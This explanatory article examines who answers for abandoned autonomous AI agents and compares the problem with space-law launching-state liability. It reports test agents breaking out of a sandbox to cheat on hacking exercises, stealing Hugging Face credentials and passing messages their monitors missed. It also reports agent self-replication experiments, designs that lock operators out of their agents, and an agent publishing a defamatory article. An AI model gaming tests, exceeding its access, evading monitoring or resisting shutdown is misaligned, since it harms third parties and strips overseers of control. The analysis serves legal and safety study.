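# Responsibility for abandoned autonomous AI agents

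## What an abandoned AI agent is

An abandoned AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that keeps choosing and taking actions after the person or organisation that started it has stopped supervising it. It may send messages, place orders, trade or publish, any of which can hurt somebody. When a tool does harm, courts usually look for the person behind it. If that person has died or stayed anonymous, or was a company that no longer exists, there may be nobody to sue and nobody able to switch the agent off. Lawyers and computer scientists have begun to ask who should then answer for the agent, who should pay for the harm, and who may stop it.

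Large-scale abandonment is still mostly in the future. Fagan (2026) grants in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that lost ownership is not a significant problem today, since owners typically identify themselves and take their profits. But this reason applies only to profitable agents. The owner of an agent that loses money or has injured a stranger has good reason not to come forward.

### Developer, operator and host

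*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as any system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without a human approving each one. The definition includes robots and agents created by other agents. Most agents in use combine a language model with other software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) groups that software by function: planning breaks a large task into small steps, memory keeps information from one step to the next, and tools let the model act on outside websites and programs. The tools make an agent legally different from a chatbot, because they allow it to run a campaign of fraudulent emails rather than only explain how to run one.

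Fagan's recurring example is a newsletter run by software that gathers articles from the web, arranges them into an email, sends it to subscribers and collects their payments. Suppose a retired teacher runs such a newsletter about garden birds, with an agent that also answers readers' letters and occasionally buys a photograph. The developer is whoever built the model or the agent software, here an AI company and perhaps a second firm that sells the newsletter program. The operator is the teacher, who started the agent, gave it its goal and can normally stop it. The host supplies the computers or the access to the model. Here, that is the cloud company that rents out the server, and also the AI company if it sells monthly access to its model.

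The agent operates under its developer's instructions as well as the teacher's. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an ordinary agency relationship has two parties, while an AI agent adds a third, its developer, whose safeguards and standing instructions run in the background. When a user asks an agent to book a holiday, for example, the developer's instructions are meant to screen out an illegal request. If the teacher disappears, those instructions stay in place and the host keeps supplying the server, at least while somebody pays for it. The developer and the host are therefore the obvious parties to turn to next, though neither chose the newsletter's goal and both may not know that the teacher has gone.

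### How an agent loses its operator

An agent is abandoned when it keeps acting but no operator supervises it any longer. Supervision means that somebody checks what the agent does often enough to notice trouble, and can correct or stop it. It does not require approving every step, because autonomous agents would then count as abandoned from the start. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes how drift in an agent's behaviour goes undetected without monitoring and compounds without correction.

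An agent can count as abandoned even if its operator never intended to give it up, because an agent whose operator has died is as unsupervised as one whose operator walked away. Property lawyers usually reserve "abandoned" for things an owner meant to give up. Abandonment can end, for instance when an heir or a liquidator takes over the agent.

The simplest way for an agent to be abandoned is for the person running it to die. One of Hu and Fangting's fictional voices is a dead trader's child, who holds the death certificate, the will and a court order but has no address at which to serve them on an agent that is still trading. Organisations can also leave agents behind. A company can legally cease to exist with months left on its server rental, and an organisation governed by online vote can lapse because its members stop voting.

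Forgetting is probably more common than either. An agent "stores the instruction, not the purpose", as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) puts it, and keeps running after the person who had the purpose has moved on to other work. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations discovered agents running that nobody had approved, while only a fifth had a set procedure for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper treats the numbers as rough. The first figure also does not measure how many agents were abandoned, since an employee may still be monitoring an unapproved agent. The second is more relevant, because it means that most of these organisations had no routine for noticing when an agent was no longer useful.

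Some agents accept commands only from whoever holds a secret cryptographic key. An operator who loses the key can no longer change what the agent does. That is enough to make the agent abandoned in the sense used here, even if the operator is still interested in it and can see everything it does.

An operator's anonymity is not itself abandonment, but it makes it easy for the operator to abandon an agent without anyone noticing. Other operators abandon agents on purpose. The policy writer Dean Ball reports in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some of them well resourced, who say they intend to release swarms of self-supporting agents, either as performance art or because they believe computation cannot be unsafe. These are second-hand reports of intentions, not of releases. Fagan quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggests a more ordinary motive, which is that an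 owner might renounce an agent to keep enjoying its services tax-free. Cowen also raises the case of an agent that creates another without any human telling it to, so that the second agent may never have had an operator.

### Untraceable, self-funding and rogue agents

An agent is untraceable if nobody can identify its operator, whether or not that operator still supervises it. If the bird newsletter's readers know that the teacher has died, the agent is abandoned but traceable. A stalker who directs an agent every evening under a false name has not abandoned it, even though it is untraceable. Fagan attributes untraceability to carelessness, deliberate concealment or the agent's own unplanned behaviour. For example, someone could carelessly lose the newsletter's ownership records while the emails still go out and the payments still come in.

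A self-funding agent earns enough to pay for its own operation. Most people who would build one want the surplus, so they have good reason to monitor it. An abandoned agent may earn nothing and run on a prepaid account until the money runs out. The harm arises when an agent is both self-funding and abandoned. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that covers its own server costs, runs for years after its owner's death and then causes harm. They argue that legal concepts designed to identify a responsible person would fail to identify one in this case.

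"Rogue" agents, which get most of the headlines, differ from abandoned ones because they disobey an operator who is still there. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with its usual safeguards reduced and in an environment meant to have no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on the exercises found flaws in an internal software store, used them to reach the internet and searched for the answers. On 10 July, one of them collected exposed passwords for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two days, agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and took more credentials.

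Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know at the time who was responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. OpenAI began halting the test runs, linked them to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. It then deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly involved and restricted access to it, according to OpenAI (2026).

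So for five days the victim faced agents that it could not trace, although they had a known operator all along. OpenAI had built the models, set them their task and supplied the computers, so it was their developer, operator and host. It supervised them poorly. One of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages in late May, and the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what that meant. But the agents were not abandoned, because OpenAI could stop them once it looked, and it did. As Ball observes, the models never left OpenAI's machines, which somebody could have unplugged as a last resort.

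Some writers object to calling AI agents "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. This is the sounder of Techdirt's two objections, since blaming a rogue machine draws attention away from the company that was running it. An earlier Techdirt piece says that the agents did literally what people had asked, which was to reach a goal by any means. That goes too far, because OpenAI had built barriers to keep the agents in, and some of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised.

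American law has so far focused on people rather than agents. The same August article describes a Ninth Circuit ruling that, under the federal hacking statute, a person does the "accessing", not the agent. It adds that the hard part is identifying that person. In the OpenAI case, a defendant was easy to identify. California sued on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleged that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If the same agents had belonged to a dissolved start-up, the state would have had the same complaint but no obvious defendant.

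### The comparison with space junk

The best-known description of the problem comes from Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, in his article "We Need to Control AI Agents Now" (*The Atlantic*, 2 July 2024). Zittrain wrote that without a framework for identifying agents, finding out who set them up, or settling who may turn them off, agents may end up like space junk: "satellites lobbed into orbit and then forgotten". He warned of chain reactions of collisions as well as single ones. Kolt quotes the passage in full and calls it a powerful analogy, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the article for its account of the broad harm agents might do.

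Zittrain explained his reasoning at more length that October in a podcast interview, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). Most services need regular payment, so the customer has to check in now and then and leaves a record tied to a name. But somebody can buy ten years of computing for an agent in advance, much as people reserve a web address for ten years, and then leave. One of Zittrain's examples is a "curse": a person with a grudge spends $500 on an agent that tries to make someone miserable wherever their name turns up online, and the agent keeps running long after the grudge has faded. He thought space junk was the right comparison because fragments make more fragments, nobody keeps a list of where AI models are running, and nobody is responsible for clearing up.

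Lawyers took to the comparison with space debris because the gaps Zittrain named are legal questions they already know how to ask: what a thing is, whose it is, and who has authority over it. Space law partly answers these questions, since treaties permanently tie every launched object to a state. The comparison is weaker for an abandoned agent because no country answers for it, as one still does for a dead satellite. An agent is also harder to predict than debris, whose path physicists can calculate, because it chooses its next move.

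The evidence for chain reactions is weaker than the term suggests. Zittrain's example is two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other. One slightly undercut its rival and the other charged about 30 per cent more, until a used book cost millions of dollars. This shows that simple automated rules can produce absurd results together, but both programs had owners. Abandonment would have mattered only because nobody would have been there to correct the price.

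### Four tasks and three test cases

"Responsibility" for an abandoned agent combines four tasks that can succeed or fail separately. Identification links a harmful act to an agent and the agent to a person. Blycha and colleagues stress that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Compensation gets money to the victim, and an insurer or a public fund could provide it even if nobody finds the culprit. Stopping the agent requires access to the machines or accounts it depends on, but not knowledge of whose it is. Hugging Face, for example, had cut off the agents on its servers before it knew whose they were. Deterrence works only on operators who have not yet left. A penalty cannot keep an operator from dying, but it might well persuade a company to switch off its agents before it closes.

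Three invented cases pull these tasks apart.

In the first case, a small furniture company has an agent that reorders timber and fittings whenever its stock file runs low. The company fails and dissolves, but nobody tells the agent, and its server rental has eight months left. The stock file now reads zero, so the agent orders more on credit from suppliers, who deliver to a locked workshop. Any supplier can look up the operator in a public register within minutes, but the operator no longer exists and left no money.

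In the second case, which is invented, an anonymous operator's agent publishes an article falsely accusing a named private citizen of fraud, then repeats the charge elsewhere. Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, describes a similar real attack by an agent whose operator was at first unknown. That operator eventually came forward, and a commentary that Shambaugh quotes found the agent's instructions "very tame", with nothing in them about being malicious. In the invented case the operator stays silent, so the victim cannot tell whether the operator is directing the agent, has forgotten it or is dead, and therefore whether the agent is abandoned.

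In the third, a programmer builds an agent that sells translations and pays for its computing out of the proceeds, then deliberately destroys the only keys that could alter or stop it. A year later, the agent starts selling its customers' confidential documents. The programmer is alive, solvent and easy to find, but can no longer do anything about the agent. A court would have to decide whether deliberately giving up control ends the programmer's liability or is grounds for it. Whatever the court decided, someone else would still have to stop the agent.

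## How an agent keeps running without its operator

To keep acting, an agent needs a running process, valid credentials, access to a model, and money. An operator normally maintains all four. Once the operator is gone, the agent lasts until one of them runs out and nobody, including the agent itself, replaces it.

The process is the agent's program running on a computer. It stops if the computer fails or the host deletes it, although many servers restart their programs automatically after a crash. Credentials are the passwords and access keys that let the agent into an email account, a shop or a bank. When one expires or a service revokes it, the agent loses that access but keeps the rest, so an ordering agent without its email password might go on buying timber without seeing the suppliers' complaints. Losing the model is more serious, because the remaining software cannot choose a next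 step. Most agents send each question over the internet to a company that runs a language model, and they lose the model if that company closes the account or retires it. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids this dependence but usually needs a more powerful computer. All of this costs money, so the money available usually limits how long an agent can run.

### Forgotten agents on paid accounts

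The furniture company's ordering agent keeps running after the company dissolves only because somebody had already paid for eight more months of server time. Automatic billing can keep an agent running longer than prepayment because it has no end date. The host charges a card every month until the card expires, the bank closes the account or somebody questions the bill. In a large company, a charge of a few dollars for one small agent may go unnoticed among thousands of similar charges.

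Reliable numbers on such agents are scarce. The survey figures mentioned earlier came from vendor-commissioned research. Blycha and colleagues write that most organisations now have agents in use without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, but they present this as their understanding and give no count.

A forgotten agent can even cover its costs through an ordinary bank account. Suppose the retired teacher's bird newsletter has 200 subscribers at $4 a month and costs $500 a month to run. Subscribers pay into the teacher's account, and the host takes its fee from the same account. After the teacher dies, the balance grows by $300 a month until the bank learns of the death and freezes the account.

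### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could operate without continuing human help. It divides the path to this independence into four levels, each of which adds an ability and makes the agent harder to stop.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, computing and money that a sponsor supplies | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
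| 2. Self-funding | Holds money, buys its own services and covers its costs | Its host or account provider shutting it down, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Sets up copies on new machines and passes on its keys and memory | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and installs changes to its own code and strategy | No single company or authority can do it alone |

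The ordering agent is at Level 1. The translation-selling agent from the earlier example is at Level 2 because its programmer has destroyed the keys but the company that rents it a server can still switch the server off.

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue, E[R], at least equals its operating cost over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C(model use) + C(tools) + C(computing and storage) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

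The last term is easy to overlook. An agent that needs three attempts to finish a job has to pay for all three but is paid for only one.

Qu and colleagues cite the company MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $24 a day. At that rate, an agent with $6,000 in its wallet and no income would last 250 days. With $12 a day of income it would last 500 days, and with a steady $24 a day it could continue indefinitely. But if income averages exactly $24 a day and varies at random, a run of low-income days will eventually empty any wallet, so an agent needs a surplus to be safe.

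Twenty-four dollars a day is a small sum, and an agent may be able to earn it. Qu and colleagues mention a LinkedIn post whose author reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts it wrote and earned about $200 in a week, or nearly $29 a day. But that is one person's account of one week, and a publishing platform might well treat 2,000 posts a week as spam.

Level 3 has its own condition, which is that the agent must create copies faster than other people take them down:

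spawn rate > takedown rate

Suppose each copy sets up another every four days on average, and defenders find and delete each copy after ten days on average. The number of copies then doubles in a little under five days. If defenders cut that average to two days, the number halves about every three days. Chance matters most at the start, when there are few copies. If copying and deletion happen at random and deletion takes ten days on average, one copy and its descendants have a 40 per cent chance of dying out. With five copies at the start, the chance is about 1 per cent.

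The two conditions conflict when copies have to rent their computers. Each new copy costs another $24 a day, and copies that offer the same service compete for the same customers. A service that is profitable for one agent can therefore bankrupt a population of copies.

Qu and colleagues also write that an operator who wants a share of the money might have all the copies use one wallet, and could then cut off their funds by emptying it. If each copy has its own wallet, the operator gives up both the income and the control. They expect the profit-sharing versions to come first because operators have more reason to build them.

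Level 4 is the least developed. An agent at this level would notice a problem, propose a change, test it, install it and undo it if things got worse. Qu and colleagues concede that such changes often damage abilities that worked before.

### How builders lock themselves out

An operator who has an agent's passwords can normally take back control at any time. Some builders give up that power so that outsiders can check that no human is secretly acting as the agent. They do this by combining a blockchain wallet with sealed hardware.

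A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. Whoever has a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in it without identifying themselves to a bank, so software can hold money this way as easily as a person can. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the ability to open accounts and move funds without identification among the features most relevant to AI.

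Sealed hardware (a trusted execution environment) is a protected part of a processor. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter what runs inside it. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its private key there, where even the cloud company's staff cannot see it. The chip also produces a cryptographic proof of which code is running, which anyone can compare with the published code. If the agent created the key inside the sealed area, and the code contains no way back in, the person who launched the agent has no more access to it than anyone else.

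Nous Research, an AI developer, handed an email account and a Twitter account for an agent called tee_hee_he to sealed hardware, and reports that its staff never had the credentials. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a timed-release recovery window, which kept developers from acting as the agent during the run but not afterwards. Builders can therefore lock themselves out for a month instead of permanently, which an operator who might die or lose interest has reason to prefer.

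Sealed hardware can keep an agent secret and protect it from tampering, but it cannot keep the agent running. Allen and colleagues distinguish these protections from constant availability, which is a strength of blockchains. But a blockchain repeats each computation on many machines, which would take far too much computation for a large language model. The model has to run on somebody's computer, and the owner can unplug that computer even without being able to read what is inside the sealed hardware. Hu and Rong write that even the person who launched such an agent cannot terminate it alone, which is true if the agent runs on someone else's machine. The machine's owner can then stop the agent, but may not know it is running there.

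Hu and Fangting argue that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but cannot die, because anyone could revive it decades later by adding money to its wallet. This is a fair description of a program stored on the blockchain itself, but it is less convincing for an agent whose memory is stored on a rented server, since the host may erase the disk once the rent stops.

### What Truth Terminal and Spore.fun did

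People discussing self-funding agents often mention two projects from 2024. Both involved large sums of money, nearly all of which came from people who found the idea exciting.

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the artist and researcher Andy Ayrey built from an open Llama model and connected to an X account. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes its freedom to post as "limited autonomy". The bot asked for funding, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Supporters then created a cryptocurrency token, GOAT, inspired by its posts. According to Hu and Rong, the combined value of the tokens peaked at $1 billion.

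The newsletter amistrongeryet, summarising the story as it spread, put the bot's holding at about $300,000, or 0.2 per cent of the tokens' total value of $150 million. The holding later grew, and Walker (2025) wrote in *An AI became a crypto millionaire* that the bot had made millions over the past year. Its posts attracted the attention, but even with a wallet it depended on Ayrey, who built it, Andreessen, who gave it money, and the strangers who created and bought the token.

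Still, at $24 a day, the $50,000 gift would keep an agent running for more than five and a half years. Even an agent that is bad at business can therefore outlast its operator if one rich admirer is willing to pay.

Spore.fun was a more deliberate attempt. Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, which supplies sealed computing, set up an arena in which agents compete to survive and reproduce. Each agent issues a token, sells it to the public and uses the proceeds to rent computing. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that an agent may create two offspring once its token reaches a "fully diluted valuation" of $500,000, which is the price of one token multiplied by all the tokens that could ever exist. This figure can be far higher than the total that buyers have paid, so the rule rewards popularity with speculators rather than an ability to pay bills. According to Phala, agents that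 fail are supposed to destroy themselves.

The agents reproduced for at least three generations. Hu and Rong (2025) studied the project in *Spore in the Wild* as an experiment in evolution outside a closed simulation. Drawing on research into the same agents, Hu and Fangting report that some lines survived market pressure and others died out, that agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and that descendants came to behave differently from one another.

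Phala describes all this as evolution "without human intervention". That is hard to accept, since human token holders vote on the character and purpose of each new agent, human buyers provide the income and Phala provides the servers. Qu and colleagues identify another weakness in such projects, most of which depend on launching novelty tokens. The agents have nothing else to sell if the trading platform changes its policy or buyers lose interest.

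### Whether agents can earn their keep

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what agents can earn. The experiment ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks in spring 2026. Their only assigned job was to keep themselves going, and every call to a model reduced their budget.

With a starting balance of $600, no agent earned enough to keep running before the money ran out, and on 9 May the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The first income that an agent earned on its own came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of its essays. Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up every five minutes on a timer, finding that it was night, and going back to sleep.

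People did much of the work of keeping the agents running by opening accounts, repairing faults and making changes the agents requested. Masumori and colleagues blame the poor earnings partly on the agents and partly on an internet that requires phone numbers and human-verification tests. They also found that a model that is good at solving assigned problems is much worse at finding problems worth solving.

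This is the best evidence for the sceptics, but it covers a harder case than many abandoned agents would face. The OpenLife agents had to come up with a business, whereas an agent whose operator has died may only have to continue one that already works, with customers, a payment account and a good reputation. The experiment also used models from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

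Qu and colleagues reply to the sceptics that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time. That is reasonable, because savings can cover unprofitable periods, but it does not show that such work will stay profitable once many agents can do it. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that he suspects competition would push the price of online piecework down to the bare minimum an agent needs to keep running, and that many agents would turn to crime because it sometimes pays better. He also says it is deeply unclear how many self-supporting agents there will be.

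### Copying onto other people's devices

Ball calls the cost of computing the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI. A program that breaks into other people's devices avoids most of this cost, because the victims pay for the electricity. It could meet the revenue condition while earning almost nothing, and it would have no hosting provider to close its account.

In tests described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that leading models could obtain computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. In October 2026, the Anthropic researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman reported much better results than in these earlier tests. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves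 across cheap household devices.

In their main result, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole copying process in a simplified network of eight machines and reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller open models completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. One with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, still got itself working on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, adds that small models' success at this setup task rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent when earlier copies left notes for later ones. This is a modest form of the adaptation that Level 4 requires.

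The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or roughly a page of text every half hour. An agent this slow could still send threatening emails but would do poorly at day trading.

The simplified network leaves a good deal unproved. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out the main limits, which Zhou and Freeman also state. The target machines had an open port that required no login, so the result is an upper bound on success against real devices. The model directing the process ran on a separate server because the target machines were too small for it, so the copies still depended on a computer that somebody could switch off. The forecast that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 is a rough estimate that assumes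 small models keep improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, was harsher. According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". These are good objections to any suggestion that a model decided to escape. They matter less for abandonment, since a person could give an agent those same instructions and then abandon it.

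The missing login is the more important gap, though other evidence partly fills it. Zhou and Freeman cite earlier research in which agents exploited a security flaw and copied a model's weights, the files that make up the model, across a cluster of powerful machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke into a real company's systems, but Ball points out that they did not try to copy their weights or find other computers to run on.

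Neither the Anthropic trials nor the July attack shows whether copies could spread faster than people could remove them. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days and nobody interfered, one infected device would become a million in about two months. That is slow for malicious software. If somebody noticed the spread, defenders would have several weeks to act while the numbers were still small.

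## Launching-state liability and registration in space law

A satellite can stay in orbit for decades after it breaks down or its operator goes out of business, and it can hit a working spacecraft or fall on a house. To address this risk, governments agreed on three treaties between 1967 and 1975 that tie nearly every launched object to at least one state. That state may have to pay for damage the object causes, even if it has little or no control over the object.

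The Outer Space Treaty (1967) sets out the general principles of space law. The Liability Convention (1972) turns its principle on liability for damage into rules for claims. The Registration Convention (1975) establishes records that help a victim identify the state to claim against.

### States answer for private companies

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The state must authorise private activities and keep supervising them. Von der Dunk explains in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* that this goes well beyond general international law, under which states are not usually directly responsible for what private parties do.

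The rule began as a Cold War compromise. According to the European Space Agency's blog, the Soviet Union proposed in 1962 that only states be allowed to carry out space activities. The United States wanted private companies to be allowed to take part. According to *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi, 2008), the two sides agreed to allow private activity and hold governments responsible for it. Most lawyers therefore treat a company's conduct in space as its state's own conduct. Pedrazzi has defended a narrower reading, under which a state escapes responsibility if it can show that it properly authorised and supervised the company.

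That dispute matters less to victims than it might seem, because Article VII covers compensation separately, and liability under it does not depend on how well anyone supervised. A state is liable for damage if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility used for it. Lawyers call each of these a launching state. *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that Germany and France build and launch from Kazakhstan, which makes all three launching states. A company is never a launching state, so if a SpaceX rocket launched from Florida crashed abroad, the treaties would make the American government liable, not SpaceX.

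The definition of "launching state" is unclear in some cases. ESA asks whether to "procure" a launch means to pay for it, to prompt it or to cause it, and states have answered differently. Some authors think that a private company's launch from the high seas would have no launching state. Pedrazzi reports that most lawyers avoid this result by using Article VI to treat the company's launch as its home state's.

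Under Article VIII, the state that has an object on its register keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. Ownership does not change when the object is in space or falls back to Earth. A country that finds another country's debris on its territory must return it. *Private Space Activities* (Capurso, 2024), a doctoral thesis, concludes that an object in space is not ownerless property, and Article VIII makes no exception for satellites that have stopped working. The thesis leaves open whether an owner can renounce ownership of a satellite. Even if an owner can, the launching states stay liable, since their liability does not depend on ownership.

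### Absolute liability on the ground, fault liability in orbit

Article I of the Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. The article also covers failed launches and individual parts of a satellite or rocket. Perry reads the definition of damage as excluding purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales while police close the street to search for debris.

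Under Article II of the Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight. The claimant has to show whose object it was and that it caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. The launching state can reduce or avoid payment only by proving that the claimant's side contributed to the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. It loses that defence if its own activity broke international law.

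Article III applies a different rule when one state's object damages another state's object, or the people and property on board, anywhere except on the Earth's surface. The launching state pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. So a launching state owes compensation if its dead satellite falls on a barn, even if everyone involved took every precaution, but if the satellite hits another state's working satellite in orbit, that state has to prove fault.

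Von der Dunk explains the drafters' reasons for the difference. People on the ground might lack the technology to find out what went wrong with a foreign spacecraft, and launching one was exceptionally dangerous. In orbit, both sides were spacefaring states with comparable knowledge that had accepted similar risks. This reasoning suits a collision between two working satellites, but it is less convincing when one of them is dead, because only the other can get out of the way.

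None of the treaties defines fault. Gabriele Redigonda, writing in Bratu, Makapela and colleagues' collection *Space Liability*, proposes measuring it against non-binding guidance such as the UN's 2019 space sustainability guidelines. Until states accept a standard like this, it is uncertain whether leaving a dead satellite in a busy orbit counts as fault.

The Liability Convention also does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals, or to foreigners who take part in the operation. Perry points out the odd result that an American whose house is hit by a US government satellite has to prove negligence under US law, while a Canadian hit by another piece of the same satellite could rely on absolute liability.

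### How several states share the bill

Launching states are jointly and severally liable under Article V, so the claimant can demand the full amount from any one of them. The state that pays can then recover from the others. The states may agree on shares in advance, but this does not limit what the claimant can demand from each. ESA gives the example of France, which is in theory a launching state for everything that Ariane 5 rockets launched from French Guiana. France and the rocket's operator therefore agreed with commercial customers on how to divide the liability.

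Article IV extends joint liability to collisions that hurt a third state. Suppose satellites from States A and B collide, and the wreckage does $10 million of damage to farms in State C. C can collect the whole sum from A without proving fault. If A was 70 per cent to blame, A can then recover $3 million from B. If nobody can determine their shares of fault, each bears $5 million. If the wreckage had instead destroyed C's satellite, C would first have to prove that A or B was at fault. Article V has no similar formula for partners in a joint launch, so they have good reason to agree on their shares beforehand.

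### Why the status never ends

ESA sums up the rule as "once a launching State, always a launching State". The drafters chose the launch as the test because it is hard to hide and part of nearly every space activity. Later events also cannot change who took part in it. A satellite keeps the same launching states after it runs out of fuel, loses radio contact or breaks apart, and after its operator goes bankrupt. According to Perry, those states remain liable even if someone else seizes control of the satellite.

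Capurso describes this as a safety net that ensures a victim always has at least one state to claim from. A government can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty or the Liability Convention on a year's notice, but neither treaty has a clause on how withdrawal affects liability for satellites already in orbit.

Perry objects that the arrangement compensates victims well but is bad at preventing harm. The state that pays may have no means of preventing the damage, while the company that caused it owes nothing under the treaties. The criticism is fair when applied to the treaties alone, but national laws partly address the problem.

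### When a satellite changes hands in orbit

Watanabe (2016), in *The Possible Liability of the State*, describes a satellite that State A launches and later sells to State B. If the satellite then causes damage on the ground, only A is liable under current space law, although B now has it. B took no part in the launch and cannot become a launching state afterwards.

The position is much the same if the buyer is a private company in State B, but Capurso argues that the duty to supervise follows control of the satellite rather than ownership. If an investor from B buys the satellite's operator but leaves its control centre in A, A remains the supervising state because its authorities can still inspect the centre and give it orders. If the buyer instead commands the satellite from a control centre in B, B must authorise and supervise it under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

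B still cannot become the official state of registry, because the Registration Convention reserves that role for launching states. Via Satellite's *Satellite Sales and International Liability* (2012) draws the same conclusion. But Capurso thinks B can list the satellite on a national register and inform the UN. Without such a notice, the UN register would still list a state that no longer controls the satellite.

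Lawyers have proposed several solutions, and Capurso finds a flaw in each. Calling B a launching state contradicts the definition. A promise by B's government to reimburse A would have doubtful legal force, and B might refuse to make one. A formal agreement between the governments would be more secure legally, but negotiating it could delay the sale, and each resale would involve another government.

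Capurso argues that B is liable alongside A, because general international law makes a state liable for activities under its jurisdiction and control. If A paid the victim, it could recover from B, which would otherwise benefit unfairly from A's payment. That would be a sensible result, but a cautious government would not rely on it, because Watanabe reads current law differently and no claims commission has ever ruled on the point.

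Via Satellite found that launching states did not appear to limit transfers, though it quotes a symposium speaker who thought they had every incentive to block foreign sales. However, Perry cites Austrian and Danish laws on approving transfers, and Denmark can require the new owner to promise to cover any liability that falls on the Danish state.

### Passing the cost to operators

A government that may have to pay for damage caused by a company's satellite has a reason to recover the money, and its main tool is the licence. A licence can set safety conditions, require insurance and oblige the operator to reimburse the state. Capurso counts almost thirty states with at least one law on licensing private space activities.

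Perry lists eight countries where a government that has paid compensation under international law can recover it from the operator. They are Austria, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Their laws often cap what the operator owes at the amount of its compulsory insurance. In the United States, a licensed launch company must insure against the maximum probable loss, and the federal government covers damage above that amount, up to a further limit.

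Suppose a falling satellite does $80 million of damage abroad and the law caps the operator's share at $50 million. The launching state owes the full $80 million, recovers $50 million from the operator and bears the other $30 million. If the operator has dissolved and its insurance has lapsed, the state bears the full $80 million. The victim's claim is the same in both cases, so the risk that the operator disappears falls on the government that licensed it.

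Private promises are less secure because, as Capurso notes, a company that buys a satellite and promises to cover the original launching state's liability may later close or run short of money. Licensing depends on regulators who understand what they are approving, and von der Dunk questions whether they still do, now that private companies can hire so many of the best engineers. Lulu Makapela, another contributor to *Space Liability*, warns that the cost of insurance can keep newcomers in developing countries out of the industry.

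Victims can often sue the operator in a national court instead of relying on the treaties. Denmark and the United Kingdom hold operators liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault.

### The crash of Cosmos 954

Only one government has made a claim under the Liability Convention in more than fifty years. The claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite carrying a nuclear reactor. The satellite went into orbit on 18 September 1977 and began behaving abnormally within weeks. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

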